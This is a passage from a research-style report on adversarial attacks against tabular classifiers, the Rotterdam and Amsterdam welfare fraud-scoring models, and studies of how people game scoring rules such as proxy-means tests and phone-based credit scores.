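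Ben-Tov and colleagues compared this with an ordinary gradient search that had a very loose limit. The table gives results for a standard neural network:

| Dataset | Fields | Ordinary search: wrong answer | Ordinary search: wrong answer and valid record | CaFA: wrong answer and valid record | Fields CaFA changed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 10 | 100% | 0.3% | 58.5% | 3.1 |
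| Bank marketing | 11 | 100% | 4.9% | 27.3% | 4.1 |
| Adult | 13 | 100% | 3.5% | 32.4% | 3.2 |

Enforcing the constraints made CaFA less successful. On the bank data, it produced a wrong answer for 78% of the records before the solver corrected them and for 45% afterwards, since the corrections often undid the effect. Stricter constraints also lowered the success rate, from about 78% of the bank records with a poor set that missed most impossible records to about 30% with the best set.

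Even the best set of constraints was a rough guide to what is possible. Ben-Tov and colleagues altered bank records in ways they knew to be impossible or very unlikely, and the constraints caught 75% of them. But about 12% of the genuine bank customers and 15% of the genuine people in the Adult test data also broke at least one constraint. One rule used to check the bank constraints is that students are single and no older than 35. It holds for 99.8% of the customers, but a validity check built on such rules would treat the record of a real 40-year-old married student as an error.

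CaFA also has no mutability constraints. In the Adult data, it could in principle change someone's sex, and that would count as one changed field, the same as adding an hour to their working week. Counting fields this way is therefore closer to measuring the effort of editing a record than the effort of changing the person's circumstances.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether altered records could exist outside the computer. They computed altered records for 11 real phishing websites and tried to rebuild each site to match. At best, they could rebuild about 55% of the sites in a way that evaded the detector. One site needed an address one character longer with one digit fewer, and a hidden piece of code that could send email, but visitors saw the same page. Constraints mined from data worked no better than keeping the number of changes small, because they missed some subtle relations between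 types of link.

A benefits claimant has far less control over their file than the operator of a phishing site has over the site. The operator chooses the address and writes all the code, so they can make almost any change that a search for adversarial examples identifies.

### What the 53 studies checked

Most experiments do not enforce every kind of constraint. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 33 of the 53 studies considered mutability, 38 structure and 28 relations between fields. Only 13 considered all three, and eight ignored the validity of the record altogether.

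Other gaps matter more to a person being scored. Only 15 studies measured transfer, which anyone who can't see or query the model has to rely on. Six checked whether the altered record still meant the same thing. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing a loan applicant's status from employed to unemployed. That single change would make the applicant a worse risk, so a refusal would be correct. Likewise, if a claimant gets a lower risk score because they found a job, the model hasn't made a mistake, and the change isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

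Of the studies in the review, 24 propose general methods, 19 concern cybersecurity and five concern finance. The remaining five cover areas such as advertising clicks and access to buildings or systems. The review does not list welfare, immigration or policing among its areas.

### How the test protocol changes the result

TabularBench, a public leaderboard for neural networks that use tabular data, combines constrained searches with a check that excludes invalid records. Benchmarks like this make results easier to compare, but the point at which a test applies the constraints can decide the outcome. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, published in August, ran the same search on the same neural network in several ways:

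- ignoring the constraints
- ignoring them during the search and discarding invalid records at the end
- repairing the record after every step
- repairing it after every step and changing only fields that the person could influence

They counted the predictions that changed while the record stayed valid, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | Discard invalid records at the end | Repair after every step | Repair and change only fields the person could influence |
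|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The loan result turns on the monthly instalment, which follows from the amount borrowed, the interest rate and the term:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ ÷ [(1 + r)ᵗ − 1]

where r is the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month costs $332.14 a month. A search that lowers the amount to $9,500 and leaves the instalment alone has created an impossible loan, and a final check throws it out. If the search recalculates the instalment as $315.54, the loan is valid. The low count of 3.7 therefore says little about how robust the model is, since it mainly reflects a search that wasn't trying to produce valid loans.

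Restricting the search to the borrower's own fields raised the number of valid altered loans that changed the prediction. Judging by the success rates in Zeng and colleagues, about 2,830 predictions changed with or without the restriction. Without it, about a quarter of the altered loans broke some other rule, and with it none did. So the borrower's own fields were enough to change the predictions. For online payments, the repair stopped the search from producing cards that were partly Visa and partly Mastercard, but the restriction then eliminated nearly all the successes, because the network relied mostly on fields the payer can't influence.

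The protocol even affected which model looked most robust. In a separate black-box test on online payments, the neural network did better than XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree model, when the constraints were ignored. After Zeng and colleagues removed the invalid records, XGBoost came first and the neural network last. An agency that picked a model for its robustness would choose differently depending on whether the test excluded invalid records.

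Defences also varied in how well they worked. The loan network's ability to rank the rare cases above the others, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.308 on unaltered records to 0.105 on altered ones, even with the restriction on fields. Adversarial training brought the score back to 0.316. Cutting off unusually high and low values, a simple form of input checking, made no difference.

These counts include predictions that changed in either direction, so some of the 2,832 borrowers may have moved from a good prediction to a bad one. Zeng and colleagues describe their limit on the size of changes as a standard stress test that doesn't represent how hard or expensive a change would be for anyone.

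### Fields the scored person cannot write

In all these tests, a mutable field is one that the software may overwrite with any permitted value. FraudBench treats loan amount, term, purpose and income as fields that a borrower can influence. A borrower can honestly ask for a smaller loan or a longer term but can't honestly state a higher income without earning it, and the benchmark counts both kinds of change alike. The three kinds of constraint check whether a record could exist, not whether it is true.

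The tests also give the attack software access to the model that a claimant lacks. Constrained Adaptive Attack and CaFA both use the model's gradient. MOEVA can work without the gradient, but it tries about 10,000 versions of each record on the model at its usual settings.

The high success rates therefore show that loan software can give opposite answers to two valid applications that differ only slightly, which is a defect even if nobody exploits it. For people, the rates are more useful as a rough upper limit, because a claimant who can influence only some of the fields will rarely do better than a program that can write any value in them. The limit is rough because a longer search may find changes that a shorter one missed.

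Of these benchmark results, the fall from 93.7 to 4.3 in the online payments data comes closest to a finding about people, because it shows how much depends on whether a person can change the fields that matter to the model. People under ICE supervision could have changed one or two of the Hurricane Score's inputs by acting differently, for instance by obtaining a travel document, but these benchmarks don't measure how hard that would be.

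## What people scored by Rotterdam's welfare model could have changed

Welfare claimants can change a field only by doing something that leads the city to record a different value, whereas the software in the tabular experiments could overwrite fields directly. Rotterdam's model is the best case for judging how often claimants could have done this, because journalists obtained the model itself and measured how its scores responded to changes.

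### How the city chose whom to investigate

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people and checks some of them every year. From 2017 to 2021, it chose many of them with a model that the consulting firm Accenture had helped to build. The city stopped using the model after criticism over bias. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analyzed the model, says it consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine yes/no questions. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones. The model used 315 features of each person to calculate a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and investigated people from the top of the list, typically 1,000 to 1,500 a year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Others had investigators in their homes, going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes.

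The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule. The label didn't separate fraud from honest mistakes, so a false positive is someone the model flagged who had neither committed fraud nor made a mistake. In the city's evaluation, the model was only 50% better than picking people at random, and random checks found something wrong in about 21% of cases. If those two figures can be combined, about 32% of the people the model ranked highest had something wrong with their benefit, and about 68% were false positives.

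Lighthouse Reports needed almost two years to get the code, the trained model and the training data. The city handed over the first two but withheld the training data for privacy reasons. It sent charts of the data instead, but the file's source code accidentally contained the real rows, without names or postcodes. By the time the journalists had the model, the city had stopped using it, so no claimant could compute a protective change while it would still have helped.

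Claimants knew far less. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's audit office, concluded that a claimant could not clearly see what part the algorithm played in an invitation. Official descriptions could also mislead. Age was the model's most influential feature by a wide margin, and the model also used the number of days for which staff had recorded someone as having physical or psychological problems. Yet the national Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* stated that the model did not process information such as age or health.

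### Copying the data and changing one feature

To test whether the model discriminated by a feature such as sex, the journalists made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to "man" and everyone in the other to "woman", and ran both through the model. Each person then had two scores that differed only because of their recorded sex. Some features had to change together to keep a record valid. For example, a record that lists someone as a parent must also list at least one child. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the city's code and data.

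This resembles Kantchelian and colleagues' search against tree models, which changes one feature at a time, so the results show which features a claimant would have wanted to change and roughly how much each affected the score. "Flagged" means scoring above the cutoff for the top 10% of the training data.

| Change made to everyone in the data | Effect |
|---|---|
| Age, from old to young | average score rises from 0.45 to 0.559 |
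| Command of Dutch, from strong to poor | 2.22 times as likely to be flagged |
| Dutch language requirement, from met 720 days ago to not met | more than 1.5 times as likely |
| Sex, from man to woman | 1.25 times as likely |
| Several features, from single Dutch man to migrant mother | more than 5 times as likely |

Changing one feature usually affects a person's score less than a comparison of real groups would suggest. Parents' share of the flagged group was 1.7 times their share of the data. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was 1.09. Most of the difference came from other traits that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship. A claimant who altered a single field would not have changed those traits.

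The training data were a poor sample of the city's claimants, which weakens some of these numbers. They included too many rule-breakers and only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model's treatment of young people rests on very few examples. Scores also ran higher in the training data than among claimants generally, so the journalists set their cutoff too high. In the copy of the data where everyone was a migrant mother, 26% of records scored above that cutoff, but nearly 50% scored above an estimate of the real cutoff.

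The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results, so the direction of the effects is probably right even where the size is not. Some of their altered records describe unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. They never received the "fraud" and "no fraud" labels for individuals, so nobody outside the city can tell whether the groups with high scores had broken more rules.

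### Who could change the 315 features

*The Mathematical Validation of AI* (Versluis, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, lists and explains the model's 315 features. Only 48 describe the person, their family or their home. The other 267 come from the city's dealings with the claimant. Of these, 83 concern contacts with staff, 30 back-to-work plans, 29 appointments and 25 job support. Most of the rest are staff assessments of the person's skills, problems and personality. One feature is the number of words in the notes on a person's appointments.

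Sorted by what a claimant could have done about them, the features fall roughly into these groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed | age, sex, children, length of a past relationship |
| Slow or costly to change | command of Dutch, district, sharing a home, days at the current address |
| Written by city staff | comments on attitude or appearance, estimate of job prospects, skills, exemptions, number and type of appointments |
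| Open to quick change | emails, calls and documents sent to the city, attendance, the claimant's own view of when they will leave welfare |

The features that the journalists found most influential are almost all in the top two groups. People cannot change their age. They can learn Dutch, but that takes years, and staff then have to record the new level in several places because about 20 features concern language.

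It isn't always clear which group a feature belongs to. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, a committee's advice on which of Rotterdam's features a city may fairly use, considered banning traits that people can't choose but found the distinction hard to apply. People can move house in principle, for instance, but where they live is often not a free choice. Someone might share a flat, which raised the score, because they can't afford the rent alone.

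Caseworkers' judgements were the basis for 54 of the model's features, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED that the Pulitzer Center reprinted. A claimant might try to make a good impression, but the model often couldn't distinguish it from a bad one. It turned each comment field into a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if the field was blank, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their notes were used in a risk score, so even a sympathetic caseworker would not have known what to leave out.

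That leaves about a dozen features, or 4% of the total, that a claimant could have altered within weeks. Six of these count incoming emails, calls and documents, three over the past year and three over the whole file. Claimants can change most of the dozen in only one direction. They can send another email but can't take back one already sent, and keeping the next appointment doesn't erase a missed one. Following the advice from El Aazani and colleagues would have shrunk this group further, because they would let cities use missed appointments and participation in job training, which take real cooperation to change, but not a preference for email or phone.

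It's also unclear in which direction a claimant should have changed each feature. A decision tree sends people down different branches, so an answer that lowers one person's score can raise another's. Lighthouse Reports' written findings concentrate on traits such as sex, language and parenthood, so they include no general rule about emails. Nobody seems to have searched the actual model for combinations of changes limited to these dozen features. A few extra calls may well have been enough to bring someone just above the cutoff below it, but only a person with access to the model could have found that out.

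### How far two hypothetical claimants could have moved

The WIRED article gives a sense of scale by starting with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changing him step by step into one of two invented claimants, Sara and Yusef. On a list of 30,000, position 30,000 is the riskiest, and people above position 27,000 were at risk of an investigation. Adding up the published moves gives these positions:

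| Towards Sara | Position | Towards Yusef | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical man | 16,815 | Typical man | 16,815 |
| Is a woman | 21,357 | Is a migrant who speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 20,211 |
| Has two children | 23,491 | Has roommates in a mostly migrant neighbourhood | 25,456 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 26,758 | Has a caseworker who doubts he will find work | 28,746 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 28,717 | | |

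In both cases the last step takes the person over the line. Yusef's was a caseworker's opinion, which he could have tried to change, but he had no way of knowing it was worth 3,290 places. Sara's was the number of days for which staff had recorded financial problems. She could have kept those problems to herself, but then the caseworker could not have referred her for help with them. Even without that record she would have been only 242 places below the line, because most of her climb came from being a woman, having children and having had a long relationship.

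The positions are approximate because the city didn't release everyone's scores. The journalists generated 30,000 random scores from the average and spread the city gave them, then ranked Sara and Yusef among these. A margin of 242 places is therefore too small to mean much. Another 1,283 people would have ranked above Sara, so in a year with only 1,000 investigations she might have escaped one anyway.

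None of the steps in the table involves the dozen features that claimants could change quickly. Claimants had little room to make protective changes, which would probably have helped only those already near the cutoff.

### When one claimant moves down, another moves up

Even if a claimant had found a change that worked, the city would have invited the next person on the list instead, because it invited a set number of people each year.

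Let q be the chance that this next person has something wrong in their file. When someone with a clean file drops off the list, the expected number of false positives changes by −1 + (1 − q), which is −q. When someone with an error in their file drops off, it rises by 1 − q. In Rotterdam q was probably somewhere between 21%, the rate in random checks, and the 32% estimated above for the whole group at the top. With q at 25%, the effect of 100 people getting away is:

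| Who lowers their score | City investigates a fixed number | City investigates everyone above a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people with clean files | 25 fewer false positives | 100 fewer false positives |
| 100 people with errors in their files | 75 more false positives | no change |

In a ranked list, then, three-quarters of the benefit to innocent people comes at the expense of other innocent people. The replacements would probably resemble the people they replaced, since similar scores often come from similar circumstances, and would differ mainly in not having had help. If an advice centre had taught all 30,000 claimants the same trick, most of their scores would have fallen together and the city would have invited much the same people as before.

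A tool that looks successful in a test on individuals could therefore do little for claimants as a group, and the benefit would depend a good deal on who got access to it. That doesn't make it wrong for one person to avoid a needless home visit.

A lower score could also hurt the person who obtained it. Claimants must report changes in their living situation and finances through a procedure that many of them don't understand, and the city reclaims overpayments. The city argued that the longer an error goes unnoticed, the more unpleasant the outcome for the resident. That argument is reasonable for people with honest mistakes in their files, but a model barely better than chance was a poor way to find them.

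Rotterdam also chose people for investigation without using the score. It picked some at random and ran themed checks, for example on all men in one postcode. Changing a record would not lower the odds of a random check. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city's privacy assessment, reports that by January 2023 the city was choosing people for these checks by random sample.

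### A new model every year

Rotterdam retrained its model every year on the latest investigations. According to the city's assessment, each version was a completely new model, and even the modelling technique could differ. Lighthouse Reports found that 70% of the features were the same in the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 models. The city says that it changed the selection four times before it gave up.

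A change that worked one year might therefore have done nothing the next, because the city had dropped the feature or the new trees split it at another value. The features that stayed included sex and language, which claimants were least able to change. The journalists tested only the last version, so the scores might have responded differently in earlier years.

Versluis's thesis suggests that changing the list of features can change who this kind of model ranks highest. Versions trained on smaller selections of the features put fewer people from some vulnerable groups in the top 10% and more from others. The data were artificial and had no verified fraud outcomes, so the experiment shows little about how Rotterdam's own retraining affected particular claimants.

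El Aazani and colleagues recommend that cities rotate their features and profiles so that the same traits don't decide year after year who gets an invitation. They worry about feedback, in which extra checks on a group turn up more errors and raise its scores further. Rotation would also make it harder for anyone to find a lasting way to lower their score.

### Amsterdam's 15 features

Amsterdam tried a much smaller model, which scored people when they applied for welfare. According to Lighthouse Reports, it used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded sex or ethnic background, and the city sent every application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up. Anyone who could see those contributions could work out how much each answer added to a score. This makes it far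 easier to find the smallest change that would avoid an investigation than it is in Rotterdam's model, which has 500 trees that mix 315 features.

Because the threshold was fixed, nobody would have taken the place of an applicant whose score fell below it. Applicants may also have had more control over their data than Rotterdam's claimants did, since a new application starts with what the applicant submits. But they would still have had to answer truthfully, and with only 15 features, small changes would have had little room to add up.

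The city's experience suggests that the model's settings mattered more than anything applicants could have done. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. The first version, tested on applications from 2021 and 2022 without consequences for the applicants, wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens. The city then reweighted the training data, giving applicants with a Western nationality more weight and those with a non-Western nationality less among cases worth investigating, and doing the opposite among the rest. On the same applications, the share of false positives was then almost equal for the two groups.

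From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real investigations. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. An applicant who had studied the first version and tried to make their record look like a typical Dutch applicant's could have raised their chance of being wrongly flagged.

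The pilot also led to more investigations than before, but the chance that an investigation found a problem hardly changed. The city shelved the model in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it would easily have fixed the excess of investigations, though not the bias. A higher threshold would have spared all the wrongly flagged applicants who scored just above 0.56, even if they didn't know the model existed.

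The evidence from Amsterdam is weaker than Rotterdam's. European data protection law kept the city from releasing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. It also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly, though the differences were small. The totals show which groups the model flagged wrongly, but not how much a different answer would have changed any one applicant's score.

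## How people respond to scoring rules, and how the rules are redesigned

Claimants in Rotterdam never saw the model that ranked them, but they found out whether the city called them in. Most people who are scored get only this kind of feedback, and how much they can learn from it depends on how the agency picks people.

### What being picked reveals

In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration began using profiles to choose airline passengers for closer checks. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argued that this was less secure than choosing passengers at random. A profile gives a person the same result each time unless the rule or their data change, so each result helps predict the next, which is not true of random selection. The paper concluded that profiling was ineffective and therefore did not meet US courts' conditions for exempting searches from the Fourth Amendment,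 which restricts government searches.

The same reasoning applies to any agency that flags people by score. Suppose an office openly checks everyone in the top 10% of scores and a random 2% of the rest. Anyone it doesn't check can be sure they are outside the top 10%. Out of every 1,000 people, it checks 100 because of their score and 18 at random, so someone it checks has about an 85% chance of being in the top 10%. If it chose all 118 people at random, nobody would learn anything about their score.

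People learn from this feedback how the agency rates them, but not why. A Rotterdam claimant who got an invitation could not have worked out which of the 315 features was responsible. Working that out would take results from many people with different records, which are also needed to train a surrogate model.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, use a probability model to examine three assumptions behind the *Carnival Booth* argument: that a hostile group has unlimited members, that the system rates each of them independently, and that nothing they learn makes them give up. They doubt all three, especially the last. In an example with invented figures, an attacker who won't go ahead without at least a 25% chance of success succeeds 41% of the time without feedback and 32% with it, because the feedback sometimes deters them.

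Their model also suggests that profiles matter less than their supporters think. Let b be the chance that the basic checks on everybody stop an attacker, e the extra chance that closer checks add, and C the chance that the profile picks the attacker out. If random selection is rare, the overall chance of stopping an attacker is:

Q ≈ b + C × e

A small improvement in b raises Q by the same amount, whereas an improvement in C is first multiplied by e, which is less than 1. Better basic checks on everyone may therefore improve security more than a better profile would, and they don't reveal to anyone how the agency rates them.

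Feedback can put off honest people too. A claimant who learns that they keep scoring high might stop claiming money they are entitled to.

### Indonesia's question about televisions

People can also guess at a rule from the questions an agency asks. Governments in poorer countries often lack tax records for most households, so they estimate income from possessions and housing, a method called proxy-means testing. Indonesia interviews about 25 million households every three or four years for this purpose. Anyone can see the questions, but the government keeps the formula secret.

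Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, worked with the government to vary the questions in the 2015 round. They randomly assigned each of the 34 provinces one question from each of two pairs. The first pair covered whether a household owned a flat-screen television and how many rooms it had. The second covered how many SIM cards it used and whether it had a modern toilet. About six months later, a separate national survey, which plays no part in deciding who gets aid, included all four questions and covered about 290,000 households.

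In the provinces where interviewers had asked about televisions, households were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning one in the later survey. Only about 11% of households reported owning one, so this was a relative drop of about 15%. The other three questions had no detectable effect, and the television effect had disappeared by the following year.

Households had changed their survey answers but kept their televisions. Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures covering 85% to 90% of the market for large flat screens and found no fall in sales. Sales would have had to drop by 61% to account for the change in the survey. The researchers calculated that at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership came from misreporting.

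Hiding a television gained people nothing, because the government never used the four new items in its formula. Televisions were still a sensible thing to hide. When the researchers rebuilt the formula with the new items, denying ownership of a television raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Televisions are also easier to hide from an interviewer than toilets.

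The experiment randomised only 34 provinces. When the researchers left out background data on each district, the television effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing four questions. The study also measured what people reported in a later survey, so it doesn't show how many had misled the interviewers collecting data for the formula.

Simple public rules can change how people live. When England and Scotland taxed houses by their number of windows, some owners boarded windows up. Indonesia's formula uses 34 kinds of possessions and housing features, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that such complicated formulas may be common because they distort behaviour less.

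### Colombia after officials learned the formula

Colombia ran a similar census from 1994 to 2003. It gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families with 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Municipalities carried out the interviews and processed the answers, using a questionnaire and software from the central government. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

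Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. From 1998 onwards, far more of them scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap widened over time. Camacho and Conover worked through the formula's roughly 16 billion combinations of answers and found that the formula itself could not produce such a gap. The gap also did not appear when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to look poor.

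They then recalculated each score from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so whoever lowered the scores had usually done it by changing the answers. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with the same schooling, earnings and possessions and a score of 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them fell below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

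Camacho and Conover estimate that about 3 million people in a country of 40 million had their scores changed. That equals a third of the number who should have qualified, and the changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

The evidence points mainly to local politicians. In the six months before a mayoral election, the gap at 47 was larger where the previous race had been close. At other times, a close race made no detectable difference. Before officials had the formula, many people believed that being interviewed was enough to qualify, and municipalities held unusually many interviews just before elections. Some families reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But families acting separately could hardly have produced 45,000 identical records, and their cheating doesn't explain why the gap appeared just after officials learned the formula.

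The people who write a record are therefore best placed to alter it. Colombian families benefited if an official wanted their vote, whether or not they had been wrongly excluded. Camacho and Conover accept that some of these families may have been in need, in which case the changes did some good. City staff in Rotterdam also wrote most of the record, but they didn't know how the model used it.

In 2003 Colombia brought in a new questionnaire with a secret formula, and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities.

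### When a change is worth its cost

Strategic classification is the theory of scoring people who change their behaviour in response to the scoring rule. It assumes that people make a change when the gain exceeds the cost. For example, someone who values a benefit at €500 will get over the threshold if that takes €300 worth of time and trouble, but not if it takes €600 worth.

The calculation is a little different when every point counts. Suppose that a higher score is better for the person, as with a loan or a grant, and that each point is worth €1. (For a risk score the signs are reversed.) With two features, someone who changes them by d₁ and d₂ ends up better off by:

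β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ − ½(c₁d₁² + c₂d₂²)

Here β₁ and β₂ are the weights in the rule, and c₁ and c₂ measure how hard each feature is to change. Squaring the changes makes each extra step cost more than the last. The next step in a feature costs about c × d and earns β, so the person stops when the two are equal:

d = β ÷ c

Suppose an office scores people on the number of messages they send it (c = 0.5) and the number of training days they attend (c = 4). The rule starts with equal weights, and then the office redesigns it:

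| | Weight on messages | Weight on training | Extra messages | Extra training days | Rise in score | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 36 | €18 |
| Redesigned rule | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 | 8.25 | €4.13 |

Messages produce 32 of the 36 points under the original rule, so cutting the weight on messages removes most of what a person can gain.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) uses this formula but multiplies the response by γ, a number that is larger for people who find it easier to change their data. If everyone had the same γ, all scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would not change. So gaming, meaning changes that people make only to improve their score, damages predictions when some people are better at it than others.

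Ordinary training picks the weights that best fit the behaviour in the training data. The redesigned method tests each possible set of weights on the behaviour that those weights would provoke. With a single feature, it chooses α and β to:

minimise the average of [ y − α − β(x + γβ ÷ c) ]²

where y is the right decision and x is what the person would do if nobody were scoring them. If γ has nothing to do with x or y, this comes to minimising:

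(b − β)² × Var(x) + β⁴ × Var(γ) ÷ c²

where b is the best weight when nobody games the rule and Var measures how much a quantity varies between people. The first term is the price of moving away from b, and the second is the confusion caused by unequal gaming. If b and Var(x) are both 1 and Var(γ) ÷ c² is 0.5, the best weight is about 0.68. If the feature becomes twice as easy to change, the best weight falls to 0.50. If nobody can change it at all, the second term disappears and the feature keeps its full weight.

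*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version, includes a simulation with three features. The first predicts the outcome well but is the easiest to change. Everyone knows the rule, and half of the people find it ten times easier to game than the other half do.

| Rule | Weights on the three features | Error on training data | Error once people respond |
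|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained on the new behaviour | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained again | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Redesigned rule | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

In an example by Björkegren and colleagues, repeated retraining alternates between two bad rules and hasn't settled after a thousand rounds. Each new rule looks accurate before it is used, because it fits behaviour under the previous rule. The researchers picked the numbers to show how much harm gaming can do, so the size of the errors means little. Rotterdam's yearly retraining probably caused no such swings, since claimants didn't know the rule.

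Earlier work was theoretical. According to Björkegren and colleagues, a 2016 paper led by Moritz Hardt showed that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, though it is manageable under some assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their behavior.

### The Kenyan phone experiment

To test the method on real people, Björkegren and colleagues imitated phone-based lending. Lenders in Kenya score applicants on how they use their phones, and about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to how a model classified them.

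They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who filled in a survey and installed an app. It recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number and length of calls, but not what anyone said or wrote. Participants got a new offer each week for about 16 weeks. The offers came in three kinds:

1. In control weeks, people earned the same however they used their phones. This showed their normal behaviour.
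2. In other weeks, the app paid for one behaviour, for instance 3 shillings for every text sent, up to 250 shillings. This showed how hard each behaviour was to change.
3. In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the person was, say, a high earner. Others had to appear intelligent or active.

In the final stage, the researchers randomly varied whether people faced an ordinary or a redesigned rule and whether they saw its weights or only the goal. Each rule used three features so that people could understand it.

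Texting was by far the easiest behaviour to change. People sent about 25 more texts a week for each US cent offered per text. A cent per weekend call to someone outside their contacts led to about one more call, and a cent for each person called during working hours led to half a call more. Incoming communication was generally harder to influence than outgoing, because it depends on other people. Averages, such as the average length of a call, were easier to change than measures of variation.

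Gaming was also 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability than for someone at the 10th. People who described themselves as good with technology found it only about 10% easier, so most of the difference came from things the survey hadn't measured.

The researchers then built the two rules for guessing income:

| Feature (cents per call or text) | Ordinary rule | Redesigned rule | Difficulty of changing it |
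|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0.591 |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Incoming texts | 0.065 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 | 0.058 |

The redesign cut the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three-quarters, but cut the weight on calls, which are about 17 times harder to change, by only about 13%.

People who knew only the goal seem to have guessed badly how to meet it. The ordinary income rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts. People told only to use their phones like a high earner made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts. Those who saw the weights made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. All four changes are small enough to be due to chance, though the difference between the groups is in the direction one would expect.

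The main result is about the typical gap between what the app paid someone and what it should have paid them, averaged over income, intelligence and activity. Payments averaged about $3 a week.

| | People knew only the goal | People saw the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Redesigned rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Showing people the weights raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The published redesigned rule did 8% worse than the secret ordinary rule, which is the useful comparison for an agency choosing between the two. However, the redesigned rule's own error rose by 13% when people saw its weights. The 2025 version gives 23% and 9.3%, and its standard errors imply a range of about 1% to 18% for the second figure.

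The experiment is a better test of the method than of scoring. The three-feature rules explained 62% of the variation in phone activity, but only 1.8% of the variation in income and 0.4% in intelligence. The final stage was also small, with 216 to 252 weekly results in each cell of the table. Participants were unusually well prepared, because the researchers had told them effective ways to change each behaviour, to imitate what people would learn over time.

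### What redesign does to protective alterations

A person who wants a better score looks for a feature that strongly affects the score and is easy to change. The redesigned method finds the same features and reduces their weights. The possible gain falls by a larger proportion than the weight, because people change a feature less when its weight is smaller, and each unit of change also adds less to the score. In the formula above, changing one feature raises the score by γβ² ÷ c, so reducing its weight to a quarter reduces the possible gain to a sixteenth.

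The remaining weight goes to features that people can hardly change, including proxies for the features that lost weight. In the three-feature simulation, the weight on the second feature rose from 0.10 to 0.50, even though it has little influence of its own on the right decision. This happened because it tends to rise and fall with the first feature and is harder to change.

If Rotterdam had redesigned its model in this way, the dozen or so features that claimants could change quickly, such as emails and calls to the city, would probably have lost weight, while age, sex and past relationships would have kept their weight or gained some. Nobody has tested this, and the evidence from Kenya can't settle it because every feature there was a behaviour. But it follows from the formula, since nothing in it reduces the weight of a feature because nobody can change it.

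Designing a rule to withstand gaming conflicts with common ideas about fairness. In their advice to cities, El Aazani and colleagues favoured features that depend on what a claimant does, such as missed appointments, but such a rule tends to give these features less weight. The conflict is smaller where a change in behaviour also changes the outcome. For example, a student who studies to pass an exam learns something, so an examiner has no reason to discourage studying. Björkegren and colleagues leave such behaviour out of their model, so their method would treat it as gaming unless an agency adapted the method.

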